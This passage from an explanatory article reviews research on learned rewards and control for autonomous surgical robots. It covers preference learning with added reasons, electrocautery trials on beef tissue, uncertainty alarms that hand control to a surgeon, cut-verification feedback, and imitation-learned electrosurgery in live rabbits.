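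Chen and colleagues tested this method in simple grid worlds with misleading clues. In one, the agent had to carry a glass of water through a gap in a row of lava to reach its goal. The water became still whenever the agent stopped, so a reward network could learn to reward still water instead of success. With the same number of comparisons, the new method had an average return of 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. Each method had only five runs, and the statistical evidence was modest. They also warn that their method may be sensitive to noisy preferences. One wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and create many false labels, which makes the method risky with raters as unreliable as those in the Atari experiment.

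The more recent *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) asks people why they prefer one attempt to another. It converts each reason into a vector with a language model and uses the vector to split the network's representation of an attempt into a part related to the reason and an unrelated part. It then trains the reward to explain the preference with the related part.

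In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. After the researchers swapped the colors, a reward trained only on preferences for this task ordered 54 percent of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised this to 60 percent, and adding the reason that the cube was larger raised it to 82 percent. When only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, the reward still ordered 78 percent correctly.

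A surgeon could similarly explain that one attempt was better because the tool stayed closer to the attachment point. The explanation might keep the network from rewarding a coincidental difference, but it could not add information that the robot's observations lack, such as whether the tissue was burnt. Hwang and colleagues also tested their method only in simulation, with computer-generated preferences and reasons.

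## What happened on real tissue, and what has followed?

Karimi and colleagues also tested the system on beef muscle, using the autoencoder, reward function and policy from simulation without retraining them. They laid one piece of muscle flat and attached a second, lifted piece to it at a single point, again within a 2.5 by 5 cm rectangle. A KUKA LBR Med robot arm held a working electrocautery tool, and a depth camera recorded the tissue. The attachment point was in a different place in each of the seven trials, and the robot succeeded in five.

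### How the robot made each cut

At the start of a trial, the camera recorded one point cloud. The policy used this and the tool's starting position to generate 200 possible trajectories of 30 steps each. They differed because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The learned reward function scored all 200, and the robot followed the highest-scoring one.

A computer can plan a whole trajectory in advance like this because each action is a position. It treats the chosen position as the tool's next location, assumes that the tissue has not moved, and runs the policy again. The robot received no new visual information after it started moving, so it could not correct the plan if the tool pushed the tissue aside.

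The robot learned only where to cut. The team programmed the rest of the procedure by hand, including the cutting motion. One rule ended the trajectory when the average and spread of the tool's positions had almost stopped changing. The tool then swung left and right across the attachment point to cut it.

### What seven trials can show

The robot succeeded in five of seven trials, or 71 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 96 percent. A robot with the 80 percent success rate seen in simulation would have a 42 percent chance of five or fewer successes, and one with a 50 percent success rate would have a 23 percent chance of five or more. The trials are therefore too few to show whether performance fell between simulation and real tissue. They do show that the system can work on real tissue without retraining, which is enough for what the team calls a "proof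 of concept".

The team ran no other policy on the beef, so it is also unclear how much the learned reward contributed. They could easily have executed a single trajectory from the policy for comparison with the best of 200.

A trial counted as a success if the tool reached the attachment point and completed the cut, so a robot could have succeeded even if it burned a wide strip of healthy muscle. The team did not report how far the heat spread, how much surrounding tissue the tool damaged, or whether it cut more than necessary.

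### Why the tool stopped short

In both failures, the tool stopped just short of the attachment point. Karimi and colleagues found that the autoencoder had reconstructed the point clouds poorly in these trials because they were unlike its training data, so the policy received a misleading description of the tissue. They think the mismatch probably arose because real tissue looks different from simulated tissue.

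Choosing the best of 200 trajectories offers little protection against this problem. The reward function receives the same faulty description as the policy, so it can give a high score to a trajectory that ends in the wrong place.

Comparing the autoencoder's output with the camera's point cloud might have caught both failures before the tool moved. This check doesn't require knowing where the attachment point is, and a large mismatch could stop the robot. The team used the mismatch only to explain the failures afterwards.

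The stopping rule may also have contributed, although the team does not suggest this. The tool's average position changes less with each new measurement, even if the tool is still moving. At step 20, a tool 10 cm from its previous average position shifts that average by 5 mm, which is the team's threshold if distances are in metres. The rule also required the spread to settle, which makes a premature stop less likely but doesn't rule it out.

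### Calling for a human

Brown and Kuntz later studied this kind of failure with a different task and policy. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) had a robot pull soft tissue into a desired shape and hand control to a person if the robot seemed likely to fail.

The robot used DeformerNet, a neural network that Thach and Kuntz had helped to develop. Its training data came from simulated robots that made random movements while holding a soft, box-shaped object. The network learned to predict each movement from the object's shape before and after it. The correct answers were already known, so training needed no rankings, reward function or human demonstrations.

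On chicken muscle, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials with good grasping points and simple goals. It succeeded in only one of 15 out-of-distribution trials, which involved poor grasping points, unfamiliar tissue shapes, or goals that required several different movements, such as folding.

To detect these failures, the team trained five copies of DeformerNet on the same data, each with different random starting weights. The robot followed the average of their predictions. Large disagreement among the networks is the usual warning sign, but the amount of disagreement was similar in successful and failed trials. The change in disagreement after the robot's first movement was much more informative. Disagreement usually fell further in trials that succeeded, so the system called for a human when it did not fall far enough.

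The team set the thresholds using 30 trials on chicken, then tested them in 20 more trials on chicken and 20 on beef. Without help, the robot succeeded in 19 of these 40 trials (47.5 percent). With an alarm based on the networks' disagreement about position, the success rate was 95 percent, counting every trial that a human rescued as a success.

| Disagreement that triggered the alarm | Trials handed to a human | Unnecessary handovers | Failures missed | Trials the robot completed alone |
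|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 23 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Rotation | 27 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Either | 29 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

With the position alarm, the robot completed 15 trials alone, fewer than the 19 it could have completed without the alarm. Thompson and colleagues say that the alarm still allowed autonomous operation in about 78.9 percent of trials, but that figure counts only the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help. The robot completed 37.5 percent of all trials alone. The alarm made the combined system more reliable without making the robot better at the task, and a surgeon who has to step in during more than half the trials saves much less work.

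The alarm transferred well from chicken to beef. Without any adjustment, the position threshold was correct in 18 of 20 trials on beef, compared with 16 of 20 on chicken. It did worse when the robot controlled one arm and a person controlled the other, going off in seven of ten trials when help was needed in only one. The rotation threshold made no mistakes on this task, so the best threshold may depend on the task.

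This method could not be added directly to the electrocautery robot, which planned everything from one view. The alarm needs a second view, taken after the robot has moved, to measure how the disagreement has changed.

### Agreement volatility

*Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper presented at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), introduced a measure that does not depend on a change over time. Volatility is how sensitive the networks' disagreement is to small changes in the input. It is high at a point on the tissue if, for example, raising that point by a millimetre would make the five predictions spread much further apart. Mathematically, it is the size of the gradient of the predictions' variance with respect to the point's coordinates.

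The measure can reveal when five networks happen to predict similar movements for an unfamiliar shape but could disagree if the shape changed slightly. Because each point has its own volatility, the system can also display a map of the regions that cause the uncertainty, such as an unusual fold.

The earlier system handed the rest of the task to a human when it detected a problem. The new one also determines when the robot should resume control. In tests on real tissue with the dVRK, adding agreement volatility improved success rates and reduced reliance on human intervention by 10 percent compared with a system that used only variance.

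Agreement volatility could in principle be computed from the electrocautery robot's single view. But if one autoencoder gave all five policies the same faulty description, they might agree closely on the wrong place. Checking the autoencoder's reconstruction would address the Utah failures more directly. Neither 2025 paper tested electrocautery.

### Checking whether the cut worked

Even when the tool reaches the right place, it may not cut all the way through. The Utah robot could not detect an incomplete cut, because its side-to-side motion did not depend on the camera images. *Feedback Matters* (Wang, Chen and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, 2025) criticizes the study for this, listing it among systems that cannot verify that a cut is complete or adapt if it isn't.

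Their robot pulls on the tissue after each attempt and tracks a grid of points around the intended cut. If two neighbouring points move far enough apart, the system treats the tissue between them as cut. The next attempt targets any remaining connections, and the robot makes at most three attempts.

On chicken, the direction of the pull greatly affected how many separated connections were detected. A controller that chose movements to open the cut towards the camera detected 86 percent as many as a human expert had labelled, compared with 6 percent for a straight pull.

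Wang and colleagues tried this feedback on artificial tissue with two cutting methods, a policy trained by behavioral cloning on human demonstrations and a hand-written planner. Neither used rankings or a learned reward. A trial succeeded if no attachments remained and the length of the cut was off by less than 2 mm. Feedback raised the success rate from 45.5 to 80 percent for the cloned policy and from 20 to 80 percent for the planner. Repeating the original cut three times without feedback did not help, with success rates of 40 percent for the cloned policy and 0 percent for the planner.

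These experiments used scissors, but the same group has worked on electrosurgery. In *ProCut* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person draws a path on the camera image and stretches the tissue, and the robot cuts along the path with an electrically powered tool. After each segment, the system estimates where the cut went. It simulates several possible cuts by weakening the connections in a model of the tissue, then keeps the one that best matches the camera's point cloud. The next segment starts from the estimated end of the cut rather than the planned end, so errors do not build up.

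ProCut has no learned cutting policy, so it uses no demonstrations or rankings. In five of ten trials on chicken skin, the robot separated the tissue along the intended path. In two others, the system correctly detected that the cut was incomplete, which could allow another attempt. The remaining three failed because of errors in identifying the tissue in the image or estimating the cut.

ProCut's 50 percent success rate is not directly comparable with the Utah robot's 71 percent. ProCut had to follow a path about 5 cm long, while the Utah robot had to remove one attachment point. But a person told ProCut where to cut, whereas the Utah robot had learned to work that out itself.

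Liang and colleagues criticize earlier work, including the Utah study, for being largely limited to controlled environments. Their own tests used thin, uniform chicken skin, and they acknowledge that their simulation ignores heat and electricity. An operator still has to find suitable power settings by trial and error.

### Copying surgeons in live animals

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) later used a policy learned by imitation to perform electrosurgery on live rabbits. The policy completed three of four appendix removals. The researchers believe it was the first learned policy to activate an electrosurgical tool in a living animal.

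The training data came from a surgeon operating on four other rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. Sensors on the instruments recorded their movements, and a camera recorded the view inside the body. This produced 849 usable demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals without electrical current, and only the final attempt on each animal cut tissue. The team trained the policy to reproduce the recorded movements and use of current, without rankings or a reward function.

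The robot was only partly autonomous. The surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to indicate each phase of the operation to the policy, and could take over at any time. In the three completed operations, the policy was in control for 15 to 34 seconds and fired the tool for three to five seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no obvious abnormality. These results are better evidence of safety than the Utah team collected, but they come from very few animals and don't measure how much tissue the heat damaged.

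The surgeon had to select the phase because a network meant to recognize it from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. This was another out-of-distribution problem, as images from the endoscope used in these operations differed from the network's training data. So unfamiliar images were still a problem in 2026, even for a policy trained on live tissue.

Yee and colleagues also found that a policy's accuracy in copying recorded actions was a poor guide to its safety. As they trained more of the policy's image-processing network, its error on recordings held back for testing fell, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 percent. Tien and colleagues had found a similar problem with learned rewards.

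These experiments weaken the argument that good surgical demonstrations are too hard to collect, at least for a short operation. But they do not offer a way to outperform the surgeon, because the policy learned only to copy.

### Replacing rankings with a description of progress

Liuchen and colleagues kept the idea of learning from imperfect attempts but used a different kind of feedback. They gave images from each recorded attempt to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model identified the furthest phase the robot reached, such as grasping or lifting, and when the robot reached it. The learning algorithm then gave extra credit to the actions around that moment.

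Rankings don't include this information about timing. The new method succeeded 75.2 percent of the time on average across five simulated surgical tasks, compared with 35.0 percent for a method based on pairwise preferences.

This does not mean that the Utah team would have done better without rankings, because its rankings came from an exact distance formula, whereas the preference method learned from images. The new method also used the recorded attempts more effectively during training, which may explain some of its advantage. In a more controlled comparison that changed only the form of the model's feedback, from a single score to a phase and a time, average success rose from 76.8 to 84.2 percent, a much smaller gain.

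In simulated peg transfer, a standard exercise for surgeons that involves moving small objects between pegs, the trained policy succeeded 73.4 percent of the time, although only 21.7 percent of the recorded attempts it learned from were complete. But the policy also practised in the simulator, where it received the true reward whenever it finished the task. The recordings came from a robot trained on a detailed hand-written reward.

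The feedback cost about $7.20 for 960 attempts. The model often named the wrong phase, but its answer was usually within one phase of the correct one. On a real robot arm, the team tested the full method only on picking up a block, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.
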